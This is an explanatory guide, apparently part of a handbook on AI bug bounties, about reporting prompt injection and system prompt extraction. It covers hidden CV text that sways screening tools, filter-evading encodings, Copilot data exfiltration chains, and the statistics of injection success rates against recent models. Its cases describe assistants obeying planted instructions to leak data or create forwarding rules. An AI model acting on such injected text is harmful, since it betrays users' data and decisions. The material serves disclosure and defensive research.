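Suppose the hidden text did nothing and the tool simply varied from run to run. Each changed application would then be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 2²⁹, or 536,870,912, possible sequences of 29 tosses, 1 + 29 + 406 = 436 contain two tails or fewer, and another 436 contain two heads or fewer. By a two-sided sign test, the probability of a split at least this uneven is therefore 872 divided by 536,870,912, or about 0.0000016.

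The report should include the result for every pair, because the totals alone can mislead. Suppose acceptances had risen only from 10 to 16. If 6 applications changed to "accept" and none to "reject", the probability is about 0.03, which is fairly good evidence. If 12 changed to "accept" and 6 to "reject", the totals are the same but the probability is about 0.24, and a triager could attribute the rise to chance.

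Of the 40 applications that the tool rejected when clean, 27 (about two-thirds) passed with the hidden text. This proportion measures the size of the effect, which a small probability does not. The test also needs 50 applications that really differ, because 50 runs of one CV would show how reliably the attack works on that CV but little about whether it works for other candidates.

Several precautions make the result harder to dismiss. The reporter should choose the applications and their number before starting, and keep the failures in the results. Running the copies in random order prevents an update halfway through from affecting only one group. A third copy with a harmless hidden sentence of similar length would show whether extra text alone changes the decision. The reporter should run the tests on an installation they control, because sending 50 false applications to a real employer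 would waste people's time and might push out real candidates.

If the tool ranks applicants against each other, one altered CV can change everyone's position, so the reporter should compare whole pools. For instance, the reporter could have the tool rank 20 applications, then add hidden text to one CV and have the tool rank them again. If the altered CV enters the top ten, the reporter can identify the application that dropped out, then repeat the comparison with other pools.

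### A flaw or a quality problem

A vendor could argue that all this concerns the quality of its model, since models make poor judgements even without an attack. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B rated one year's clean papers 2.43 points higher than human reviewers did, on a 10-point scale. A visible boast may also raise a score, and nobody would call that a security flaw. The vendor could add that the customer chose to rely on the tool and could have read the applications.

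But an ordinary error does not let a candidate choose the result. An attacker who can turn two-thirds of rejections into acceptances controls part of someone else's decision, and better average accuracy would not necessarily prevent that. If the text is hidden, there is also a specific flaw to fix. Lin proposes comparing the text that software extracts from a file with the text it recognises in an image of the page. This would expose white text and should also expose the altered font, because the two versions would differ.

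The argument for a bounty is strong when a decision-making tool lets a stranger's hidden text determine the outcome and the reporter can show who was harmed. It gets weaker as more human judgement comes between the tool's output and the outcome. If the only effect is a slightly more favourable review that an editor reads alongside three others, the vendor's feedback channel is probably the right place to report it.

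Programmes have been moving away from such reports. Google's current AI programme has no clear equivalent of the 2023 rule on decisions, and Microsoft has narrowed its rules. OpenAI might consider a case with plausible and material harm, but its rules do not mention decisions about third parties. Confirmed payments for injections whose only effect was a changed decision are also hard to find. The report about Hai is the closest public case. Cyrex Entertainment writes that HackerOne had offered a bounty for manipulating the assistant, but it is unclear whether the two researchers received one.

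## When an extracted system prompt counts as a flaw

When a user gets an assistant to reveal its own system prompt, it is often hard to identify a victim. By comparison, an email that creates a forwarding rule has a victim, and a CV that fools a screening tool usually does too. In 2023 Google and Microsoft both offered to pay for at least some reports of system prompt extraction. Most programmes have since stopped treating the prompt itself as something to protect, so a reporter now has to show that it contained something sensitive or led to a more serious flaw.

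### How the rules narrowed

Google's October 2023 criteria covered extraction of the preamble, its name for the system prompt, "only when sensitive information is present in the extracted preamble". Google did not define sensitive information, but the same table covered extraction of training data that leaks "sensitive, non-public information", and a panel would probably have applied the same standard to prompts. Under that standard, a support address that was also on Google's website would not have counted. The preamble clause was still in the rules of Google's abuse programme in March 2025.

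SecurityWeek lists eight categories for Google's current AI programme, and prompt extraction is not one of them. The nearest are leaks of sensitive information and theft of a model's parameters. A system prompt is not a parameter, because the application adds it to the input and the vendor can rewrite it without retraining the model. An extracted prompt could still qualify as a leak if it contained a customer's data. It is less clear whether it would qualify if it contained only Google's own confidential information, since the press describes the leak category in terms of harm to users.

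Microsoft has reversed its position on extracted system prompts. When it opened its programme for AI features in Bing in October 2023, it listed revealing Bing's "internal workings and prompts" among the flaws it would reward, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft launches AI bounty program to find vulnerabilities*. Rewards ran from $2,000 to $15,000, but only for flaws that Microsoft rated Important or Critical, so many extracted prompts might have earned nothing even then. In November 2024 Microsoft removed the list and referred researchers to its severity classification, where it now states that the ability to extract or reconstruct a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Its Copilot programme also lists attempts to leak all or part of the prompt among the issues that typically earn no bounty.

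The classification covers extraction by interacting with the service "or otherwise", which, taken literally, would include finding a prompt in an unprotected storage folder. But Microsoft assesses information obtained through faults such as misconfigured storage under its ordinary rules on information disclosure, so someone who finds a prompt that way should report the open folder, which may contain more than the prompt.

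When an attack makes a model reveal another user's input, Microsoft rates the severity as Important if the input is confidential and Low if it is not. An attacker might use the same technique to obtain a system prompt, but the prompt does not belong to a victim, as another user's input does.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty does not mention system prompts. It accepts model outputs that return proprietary information related to reasoning, which probably means the raw reasoning a model writes before its answer. It also accepts vulnerabilities that expose other proprietary information belonging to OpenAI. ChatGPT's system prompt might count as proprietary, but OpenAI could reply that a model repeating its instructions is not a vulnerability. A prompt that another company wrote for a product using an OpenAI model isn't OpenAI's information.

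Mozilla's 0DIN programme publishes conflicting prices for prompt extraction. Its *Program Scope* sets a price of $100 but marks extraction as not applicable for every model listed, including the catch-all entry for other models. Its terms, last updated on 2 October 2026, start extraction at Low severity, which pays up to $500. *AI Bug Bounty*, a promotional page, lists it at Medium severity and $2,500. The terms refer researchers to the scope list for the latest information, so 0DIN most likely pays nothing for extraction alone. Researchers can check first by sending a short summary, which 0DIN offers to assess within three business days.

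0DIN has also shifted its attention from a model's answers to its actions. When it announced that it would accept reports about agents, it argued that an attack on a model's answers usually produces prohibited text at worst, whereas an attack on an agent can steal data or overwrite files.

| Programme | The prompt on its own | What could still qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Google, criteria of 2023 | Out of scope | A preamble that contains sensitive information |
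| Google, AI VRP of 2025 | No category in the press accounts | A leak of a victim's sensitive data |
| Microsoft, Bing programme of 2023 | In scope, with payment only for Important or Critical flaws | Other confidential information about Bing |
| Microsoft, Copilot, current rules | Not a vulnerability | Another user's confidential input |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Not mentioned | OpenAI's proprietary information, including about reasoning |
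| 0DIN | $100 in principle, but closed for every listed model | An injection that reads data without authorisation |

### Neither a secret nor a security control

OWASP makes the most widely cited case for this change in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of ten major risks in applications built on language models. OWASP argues that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

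The prompt is a poor secret because users can learn most of it without seeing the text. According to OWASP, attackers who send an assistant messages and study the replies will almost certainly work out many of its restrictions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a similar approach from 2026, in which researchers at the security company Varonis questioned Copilot about itself and went on to find a chain of flaws that leaked sensitive data. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws.

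The system prompt is a poor security control because the model may not follow it, and an injection can override it. OWASP recommends that software outside the model enforce permissions through deterministic, auditable checks. It also recommends dividing tasks that need different levels of access among several agents, each with the fewest permissions its task requires.

If both points are right, the underlying flaw is either that the developer stored sensitive data in the prompt or that the application relied on the model for a check that other software should have made. Hiding the prompt better would not fix either mistake.

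OWASP still lists prompt leakage as a risk, but one of its examples is weaker than its overall argument. In the example, a bank chatbot's prompt gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan amount of $10,000. OWASP claims that attackers could use this information to get around the limits. However, knowing the daily limit doesn't help a customer exceed it if the bank's payment system enforces it. If only the prompt enforces it, a customer could exceed it by accident without having read the prompt. A tester with an account at the bank would therefore learn more by attempting a $5,001 transfer than by extracting the prompt.

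### When the prompt is a business secret

Developers can reply that the prompt may be the most valuable thing they own. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) observe in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that many products run on a model anyone can use, so the developer's contribution is largely the prompt. Someone who obtains the prompt can more or less copy the product. People also buy and sell prompts on online marketplaces.

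Someone copying a product also needs to know which model it uses, and Zhang and colleagues could often identify it. They set up 60 test services, ten on each of six models, and extracted a prompt from each service. They then gave each prompt to the six candidate models and picked the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing.

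The loss can therefore be real, but a bounty programme can do little about it, because paying for individual extractions may not help a vendor prevent later ones. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any answer sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It reduced the success rate of their basic attack to zero on three models, including GPT-4. They then changed the attack so that the model disguised its output in a form they could reverse. With Llama-2-chat-70B, the largest of the three models they tested this way, they still recovered between 68% and 80% of prompts, depending on the collection of prompts. The small Alpaca-7B leaked almost nothing, because it could not follow the instructions for disguising the text. Better models can disguise text in more ways, so Zhang and colleagues doubted that any output filter would keep working as models improved.

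The case for a reward is stronger on a platform where customers build their own assistants. If the platform promises customers that users cannot read an assistant's instructions, extraction breaks that promise and harms someone other than the vendor. A reporter should quote the promise, though the vendor may still decide that the right fix is to withdraw it.

Some business information also has a direct cash value. Suppose a second-hand shop uses a chatbot to haggle, and its prompt contains an instruction to accept any offer above £400 for a guitar. A buyer who extracts the prompt will offer £401. This harms the shop more clearly than a copied writing style would, and Google might well have considered the figure sensitive under its 2023 criteria. But OWASP's remedy works here too. The shop can keep the minimum price in software that accepts or rejects each offer, so the model never has the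 figure. A buyer could still find it by raising the offer a pound at a time, unless the software limits the number of offers.

### When extraction leads to something worse

A stronger reply to OWASP is that extraction helps attackers find other flaws. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how Rehberger looked for new tools in Microsoft's Copilot for business users. Copilot refused to list them when he asked directly, but he got the names by asking in another format. One name led him to check whether Copilot could display HTML, and he found a separate feature that did. He used that feature to send the contents of a victim's email to his own server. In the Edge browser, the extracted prompt and tool list included a new tool for opening web pages, which he used to leak a user's saved memories.

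Microsoft paid a bounty for the main flaw, CVE-2026-24299, in December 2025 and finished fixing it on 5 March 2026. The tool list had saved Rehberger time, but the harm came from a feature that could fetch material from an outside server and so send data out. An attacker who found that feature another way could have done just as much damage.

Microsoft treats similar clues from conventional software the same way. Its Copilot rules also exclude disclosures of server names, network addresses and most stack traces (error listings that show which parts of a program were running), all of which help an attacker choose a target. A reporter is better off describing the extraction as the first step and asking for a reward for the flaw it led to.

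Rehberger noticed that Microsoft was putting more and more effort into preventing extraction. Getting the prompt in German had once worked for him, but it failed when he tried it again in 2026. Microsoft evidently sees some benefit in keeping its prompts private, perhaps because it slows attackers down. It can still refuse to pay for extraction without contradicting itself, since a vendor can want an obstacle without treating every way around it as a vulnerability.

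Other vendors publish their prompts. Anthropic published a version of Claude 3's system prompt in March 2024, and 0DIN's entry for Cohere's Command R links to Cohere's documentation on preambles. Extracting text that the vendor has already published reveals nothing new. Publication also shows that the vendor does not rely on keeping that text secret, although other companies may have put more sensitive material in their prompts. A published prompt may be out of date, or may omit tool descriptions or details that the application adds for a particular user. Before reporting an extracted prompt, it is worth comparing it with any published version and examining only the differences.

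### Judging what the prompt contains

The value of a report depends on what the extracted prompt contains, so a reporter can go through the prompt line by line. The following cases are invented.

If a travel agency's assistant has an access key for a hotel-booking service in its prompt, anyone who extracts the prompt can copy the key. The leak is a serious flaw if the key works and opens other customers' bookings, but it may be harmless if the key has expired or is a public identifier meant to appear on web pages. The reporter should not look through real bookings to find out. The agency can test the key instead, then replace it and have the software that runs the tool call add the new key, so that it never enters the model's input.

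A clinic's assistant might add each patient's name and next appointment to the system prompt. A patient who extracts their own appointment learns nothing new. But if a fault in how the application stores prompts causes the assistant to reveal the previous patient's appointment, it has leaked medical information between patients. The reporter can prove this by entering an invented phrase in one test account and extracting it from another. The report should lead with the leak between accounts, because a triager who sees "system prompt extraction" in the title may close it unread.

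Private endpoints, the network addresses where internal software accepts requests, are more ambiguous. Suppose the prompt of a wholesaler's assistant contains the address of the company's stock system. If the system requires a login, the address only shows an attacker where the system is, much like the server names that Microsoft excludes. If the system accepts requests from anyone, the flaw is the missing login. The reporter should check that the stock system is in scope before sending it any requests, because permission to test the assistant may not cover other systems.

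An extracted prompt might tell an employer's HR assistant to disclose salaries only to managers. The software may also verify who is asking, so the instruction alone doesn't prove a flaw. The reporter can check by creating a test employee with an unusual salary, such as £41,273, then signing in as a second test employee who isn't a manager and claiming to be one. If the assistant gives the exact figure, the software has supplied a record that this employee had no right to see and relied on the model to withhold it. The flaw is the missing access control. It would exist even if nobody had extracted the prompt, and rewording the instruction would not fix it.

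Finally, a shoe shop's AI assistant has instructions to be friendly, give the date, recommend the shop's own brands and avoid discussing competitors. If someone extracted these instructions, the line about its own brands might embarrass the shop, but no customer's account or data would be less safe, and none of the current programmes would be likely to pay for the report.

A useful test is whether the problem would remain if the vendor could hide the prompt perfectly. The wholesaler's open stock system and the missing check on salaries would remain, so the reporter should present those as the flaws and use the prompt as supporting evidence. Hiding the prompt would protect the travel agency's key and the clinic's appointments for a while, but the vendor should still move that data out of the prompt, since someone will probably find another way to extract it.

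### Russell's reports on Copilot

The security engineer John Russell and Microsoft disagreed publicly over this issue in January 2026. A blog post by the technology company TecnetOne sets out both positions. Russell had reported that direct and indirect prompt injection could expose Copilot's system prompt. He had also bypassed Copilot's file type limits by encoding a forbidden file as plain text and rebuilding it during the session, and had run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. He counted these as four vulnerabilities, presumably treating direct and indirect injection separately.

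Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion. The company said the behaviour did not cross a defined security boundary. The effects stayed within the user's own session, and Russell had not gained access to data or privileges that he did not already have.

Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs. He argued that Copilot's behaviour was therefore a failure of validation, not an unavoidable limit of language models. Others thought it was such a limit, because models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

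Russell's comparison is a fair answer to the claim that nothing can be done. It is less effective against Microsoft, whose stated reasons concerned harm and boundaries. Claude's refusals suggest that Microsoft could make Copilot stricter, but they do not show that the current behaviour harms anyone. A few refusals are also weak evidence that the same methods would still fail if reworded.

Microsoft's published classification already settled the outcome for the system prompt. The file bypass drew the most attention and is harder to judge. If the limit on file types exists to protect software that other customers share, a rebuilt file could be dangerous, but Russell would have had to show that it affected that software, and rebuilding the file within his own session did not show this. Running commands in an isolated environment resembles the GitHub update jobs discussed earlier, where only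 escaping the sandbox counts as a flaw.

Russell's indirect injection was probably his best starting point, because it lets someone other than the user steer Copilot. As described, though, it only exposed the prompt. About a week later, Microsoft patched Copilot against another attack, which HackingPassion reports could leak data including a victim's conversation history and the names of recently used files. If Russell had used his injection to obtain another test account's data, Microsoft would have found it much harder to close the case.

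### Whether the text is real

A model may invent a plausible system prompt when someone asks for one, so fluent and detailed text does not prove that an extraction is genuine. When a Twitter user claimed to have obtained Bing Chat's prompt in 2023, for example, outsiders had no official copy to compare it with.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by first testing their method on 853 prompts they already knew. They made 105 different requests for each prompt, starting a new session every time. They wrote five of the requests themselves and used GPT-4 to rephrase those into another 100. To save money, they used only the 15 most effective requests when testing GPT-4. Recovering one prompt cost less than a dollar.

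They counted an extraction as exact if every sentence of the real prompt appeared in it word for word. Because this would reject an extraction over a changed capital letter, they also used an approximate measure. Let *p* be the real prompt and *g* the guess, and let LCS(*p*, *g*) be the length of their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The guess counts as an approximate match if

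LCS(*p*, *g*) / length of *p* ≥ 0.9.

The following are averages over three collections of prompts for five of the 11 models:

| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| Vicuna-1.3-13B | 74.1% | 93.3% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |

Alpaca-7B had the lowest approximate score and Llama-2-chat-70B the highest. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama models all revealed the system prompt even though markers separated it from the user's text.

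An attacker on a real service does not know the prompt, *p*, so Zhang and colleagues also needed a way to recognise a good guess. They trained a small language model to estimate how much of the prompt an extraction contained by comparing it with other extractions of the same prompt. The training data was 16,000 extractions from a separate set of known prompts. They reasoned that different requests are more likely to produce the same text if that text is in the prompt. The method then chose the extraction with the highest estimate.

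Guesses to which the method assigned at least 90% confidence were right more than 90% of the time for five of the six models in the main comparison, and about 80% of the time for the sixth, Alpaca-7B.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and one of the three collections left out any conversation longer than 256 tokens, while a modern agent's prompt may include long tool descriptions. The 90% threshold is also too loose for some bug reports. An extraction could miss 25 tokens of a 250-token prompt and still count as a match, and those 25 tokens might include an access key.

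In March 2024 Zhang and colleagues extracted the system prompt of Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages, translated the results back into English, and compared them with the version Anthropic had published. The extractions agreed with one another and closely resembled the published version, but they all lacked the same three sentences and included one that Anthropic's text did not. Zhang and colleagues thought Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the nine days between the dates of the two versions. The model could also have produced this pattern by consistently omitting the same sentences, and only Anthropic could say which explanation was right.

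Extracted details can also be checked against the product's behaviour, as in Rehberger's 2025 work on Copilot's memory. His list of Copilot's tools included one for saving memories, and he then got Copilot to save a false memory that appeared in later conversations. A made-up tool name would have been unlikely to match a working feature so well. When he listed the tools again in 2026, some of them had new names. Extractions months apart can therefore differ even if both are accurate, so a reporter should repeat extractions close together and record the time of each.

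### Two extractions that agree

A small invented example shows how much agreement proves. A parcel company has an assistant, and a reporter extracts its system prompt in two separate sessions:

- First extraction: "Help customers track parcels and never promise a full refund"
- Second extraction: "Help customers track parcels but never promise a refund today"

Each text has ten words. The longest series of words they share in the same order has eight ("Help customers track parcels never promise a refund"), so the overlap is 80%. That looks like good evidence that the text is real.

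As a control, the reporter then tells a similar model only that it works for a parcel company and asks it to write a likely system prompt. It writes "Help customers track parcels and never share personal data". Five of the eight shared words (help, customers, track, parcels, never) appear in the control, although this model never had access to the company's prompt. That leaves only three shared words to explain, "promise a refund", and many shops would give their assistant an instruction about refunds anyway.

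A model may produce the same invented text in two sessions because its training is the same and the requests are similar, so matching outputs are not independent evidence that the text is the real system prompt. Matching specific details are better evidence than matching common phrases. If a model's four-digit numbers were completely random, a second session would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of repeating the first session's number. But models produce some numbers more often than others, so a repeated 1234 would be very weak evidence.

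Now suppose the company's own copy has 20 words: "Help customers track parcels and never promise a refund. Send refund requests to the finance desk at internal extension 4471." The first extraction has nine of these words in the right order (45%), and the second has eight (40%). Their 80% agreement with each other did not show that both had missed the whole second sentence. That sentence contains the extension number, the only detail an outsider could not have guessed.

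The vendor can tell in minutes which words of an extracted prompt are real and which are missing by comparing it with the prompt in use at the time. Microsoft asks reporters to include the conversation's ID, which should help it find the right session. If the report concerns an access key, the vendor can simply search its prompts for that key, but it still has to check separately whether the key works and what it opens.

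Some reports don't need a check that the extracted prompt is genuine. When the HR assistant gives an ordinary employee the test salary of £41,273, that figure proves that the access control is missing. The flaw exists even if the reporter misread the prompt or the model invented every word of it.

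## Measuring how often the attack succeeds

Google's bounty staff have sometimes failed to reproduce a flaw in an AI product even though the report was well written and included a clear video. Google explained in its 2024 review of the programme that when the reporter's prompt does nothing, staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works about once in a hundred times and they need to keep trying. A reporter who measures the success rate and describes the conditions helps them decide when to stop.

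### Why the same email gives different results

At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The application then usually samples one, meaning it picks at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the mail assistant has read the attacker's email, and the model gives a 30% probability to the token that opens a tool call and 70% to the one that begins an ordinary summary. About three in ten runs will then start with a tool call, even though the input is the same each time.

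A vendor may also replace the model behind a product without renaming the product, and Google found that even closely related models can respond differently in ways that aren't obvious. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) gave their attacking system up to 150 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. It failed in 3 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and in 31 against Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google also says that further tuning can make a flaw disappear and later reappear.

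The attacker's email is only part of the input. The system prompt may differ between the phone app and the website, and earlier messages or saved memories can make the model more or less likely to follow the injected instructions. The format matters too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, gave models the same web pages in three text formats and asked them to spot the injections. Of the attacks GPT-OSS 20B caught, it caught 18% in only one of the three. If an application changes how it converts pages to text, an attack may start or stop working.

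Account settings can affect an attack's success more than chance does. If one user's assistant asks before creating a forwarding rule and another's doesn't, the same malicious email might never work on the first account and nearly always work on the second.

### What the 50% rule leaves open

For third-party injection, OpenAI requires that the attacker's text "reliably" hijack the victim's agent and that the behaviour be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the programme also requires every issue to be consistently reproducible. The 50% figure is presumably how the programme defines consistency for injections, since an attack that fails half the time wouldn't normally be called consistent.

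OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of trials. Two successes in two attempts is a 100% success rate, but an attack that works half the time would produce the same result in a quarter of such tests.

It also does not require a fresh session for each trial. If a reporter repeats the attack in one conversation, the model's input includes the earlier attempts. An earlier success shows the assistant obeying the attacker, which may make another success more likely, while an earlier refusal may make it less likely. Chen and colleagues reset their test environment to the same saved state before every attempt. Repeated trials on the mail assistant need the same reset as the before-and-after test.

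The third gap is the definition of success. Suppose that in 20 runs the assistant issues the tool call 17 times, the mail service stores the rule 15 times, and a copy of a test message reaches the attacker 9 times. The success rate is 85%, 75% or 45%, depending on which stage counts. OpenAI's wording covers both harmful actions and leaks, so the 75% rate should apply if the report describes the stored rule as the harmful action, while the 45% rate applies if it claims a leak.

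Researchers avoid this ambiguity by defining success before they start. Kurakin and colleagues counted an attack only if the model called the right tool with every numerical detail correct and the text details almost identical to the target. Chen and colleagues checked the agent's answer, the changes in the test environment, or both. They also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged that page as an attack when asked separately. Because a model's ability to recognise an injection is a poor guide to what it will do, a reporter should judge each run by the settings page, even if the assistant's reply contains a warning about the email.

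Microsoft asks for reliability without specifying a required success rate. Its earlier rules, in *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, describe a reliable proof of concept as one that works "within a reasonable period of time". Since 20 October 2026, Microsoft (2026) has classed each report as Complete or Not Complete, and a Complete report needs a reliable, minimised proof of concept. A report without one may still earn a smaller award from Microsoft, whereas an unreliable injection doesn't qualify at OpenAI.

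### How many trials are enough

A reporter who wants to show that an attack works more than half the time can ask how often an attack with a rate of exactly 50% would do as well by luck. With *n* independent trials, the probability of at least *s* successes is

[C(*n*, *s*) + C(*n*, *s* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose which *s* of the *n* trials succeed.

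If an attack succeeds half the time, all 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sequences of success and failure in ten trials are equally likely. Ten of them contain nine successes and one contains ten, so the probability of nine or more is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. Another 45 contain eight successes, which raises the probability of eight or more to 5.5%. The usual standard of one-sided 95% confidence requires a probability of no more than 5%, so nine successes in ten trials are enough, but eight are not quite enough. In 20 trials, the minimum is 15 successes (2.1%), since the probability of 14 or more is 5.8%.

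| Trials | Successes needed | Probability if the true rate is 50% | Chance that an attack with a true rate of 70% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 17% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% |
| 30 | 20 | 4.9% | 73% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% | 86% |

The last column shows why it helps to run more than ten trials. An attack that works 70% of the time comfortably meets OpenAI's requirement, but it would succeed in at least nine of ten trials only about one time in seven. With 30 trials, it would pass nearly three-quarters of the time.

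OpenAI has not asked for this level of proof, and a triager may accept six successes in ten. The calculation matters most when the vendor's results differ from the reporter's. If an attack works exactly half the time, 38% of ten-attempt tests will produce fewer than five successes, so a triager who sees four has not refuted the report. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below half, the triager would need to see at most one success in ten.

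These probabilities assume that the reporter chose the attack before counting, but reporters usually try several wordings and keep the best. If someone tests 20 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a true success rate of 50%, there is a 19% chance that at least one succeeds nine or more times. Reporters can avoid this problem by picking a wording from the first round, running it again, and reporting only the second round's success rate. They also need to fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the count looks good also inflates the reported rate.

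### Whether half is the right threshold

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 50% chance of working at least once in 69 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100. An attacker who emails 100,000 people and succeeds with 1% of them gets into 1,000 mailboxes. OpenAI's rule would exclude this attack, although it could harm far more people than a reliable attack that the attacker must tailor to each victim.

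Failed attempts can expose the attack. A victim may notice repeated strange newsletters, and a spam filter may block later ones. When Salt Labs tested Manus, the agent warned its owner about the first malicious email. But if the assistant summarises a failed email as usual, the victim gets no warning.

A vendor still has good reasons to want a minimum rate. If an attack works 1% of the time, a triager would need 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed once. At two minutes a trial, that is about ten hours of work on a report that may turn out to be wrong. For an attack that works half the time, five trials give a 97% chance. After a repair, five failures in a row are good evidence that an attack no longer works half the time, but engineers would need 299 to be equally sure that they had reduced the success rate of an attack that worked 1% of the time.

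Rare successes are also harder to attribute to the injection. Suppose a forwarding rule appears once in 100 runs with the injected text and never in 100 control runs. If the text had no effect, a single stray rule would still have a 50% chance of appearing in the runs with the injected text. If the rule used an unusual forwarding address found only in that text, this would show that the injection caused it, but many attacks leave no such evidence.

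A minimum success rate of 50% is therefore defensible as a way to limit triage work, but it measures danger poorly. A vendor could set a much lower minimum for reporters who supply identifiers for the successful sessions, since its staff could look up those sessions instead of reproducing the attack. It could also keep reports with low success rates in scope and account for the rate when it rates severity, which already depends partly on likelihood.

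A reporter with a low success rate should look for a condition that explains the failures. If an attack works in 18 of 40 runs, its 45% rate is too low for OpenAI. But if all 18 successes came from the 20 runs with saved memories switched on, the rate is 90% with memories on and zero with them off. The reporter should confirm the pattern with new runs, then state the condition and whether it is the default. OpenAI doesn't say whether a rate under a stated condition counts, but a triager can at least see the attack work by switching memories on.

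### When attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts can be badly wrong if the attempts succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose an attack works on 1% of accounts because it needs an unusual setting, and it always works on those accounts. Sending it to 100 randomly chosen people gives about a 63% chance of at least one victim, as before. Sending it 100 times to one randomly chosen person gives only a 1% chance, because every attempt has the same result.

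Attempts also stop being independent when an attacker learns from failure. Chen and colleagues tested both fixed and revised injections on 1,024 tasks. Most of the starting injections came from real websites. In the tests with revision, other models rewrote each failed injection based on the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all.

The measured success rates were lower than the formula predicts for one model and higher for another. The original injections worked on 2.05% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5. If every attempt had that chance, 64 attempts would succeed on about 73% of tasks, but they succeeded on only 31%, even when the injections were rewritten. Most tasks must have been much harder than the average suggests. Against Kimi K2, an older model, the original injections worked on only 0.59% of tasks. The formula predicts success on 32% of tasks after 64 attempts, but the measured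 rate was 95%, so rewriting the injections helped greatly.

A vendor that tests only the exact text in a report may underestimate the risk. A reporter who has tried variants should give a separate count for each, because a combined total would hide which one works.

### Success rates against 2026 models

These are Chen and colleagues' results for four models released in 2026. An attack with a state-changing goal has to alter something in the application to succeed, which is closest to what a report about a forwarding rule must show.

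| Model | Original injection | Within 64 attempts, all goals | Within 64 attempts, state-changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |

State-changing goals were harder to achieve against every model, especially the two most resistant ones. Attackers got Sonnet 5 to give a false answer on 41% of tasks. In these tests, they could see how the agent behaved after each failed attempt, which an attacker who emails a stranger usually can't.

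Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents shared notes and made up to 320 attempts in total at each scenario. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, they succeeded against Argon itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within 320. The figures against Gemini 3.8 Flash were 66% and 90%. The attack succeeded in 99% of scenarios against each of three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Weaker attacking models almost never succeeded against Argon.

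The attacks in this test aimed to trigger harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's vital signs after a tutoring booking. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals because a model that accepts an injected instruction may still refuse to carry it out if the action is harmful. Real attacks may therefore succeed less often. The Gemini models also ran without the defences that normally surround them. In a separate test with Google's defences switched on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 older scenarios within 25 attempts. The two tests differed in too many other ways to show how much of the gap was due to the defences.

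Success rates per attempt are much lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian and colleagues, reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since replaced both.

OpenAI asks for the rate at which the reported attack succeeds when repeated, and none of these figures measures that. The competition's average includes every failed idea, while the two automated tests stopped as soon as an injection had worked once. An injection that first succeeds on its fortieth attempt might work on most later attempts or on none. A reporter can cite such studies to show that a type of attack is plausible, but only repeated runs of the reported attack against the actual product will show whether it succeeds more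 than 50% of the time.

### What to record about each trial

Before starting, the reporter should write down the number of trials, the exact request the user will make and the change that counts as success. The record should then contain:

1. the product, the model name if the product shows it, and the version of the app or browser
2. the date and time of each run, with the time zone
3. the type of account, its language, and its settings for memory, confirmations and connected services
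4. the conversation identifier for each run
5. the exact injected text and the file or message that carried it
6. the result of every run, including failures, and the stage at which each failure occurred
7. the control runs, under the same conditions and preferably in equal number

Microsoft asks reporters for the conversation identifier, which they can get by typing "/id" in Copilot. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, it also asks them to flag the conversation with the "thumbs down" button. Google wrote in 2024 that it would look for ways to collect the necessary details without compromising users' privacy, so reporters can't assume that Google already has those details.

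The dates of the runs can explain a puzzling success rate. If an attack works in all ten attempts on Monday and in none of ten on Thursday, the average is 50%, but the vendor most likely changed something in between. Microsoft requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of Copilot, so Monday's results alone would not qualify. Repeating a few runs just before submitting helps confirm that the attack still works.

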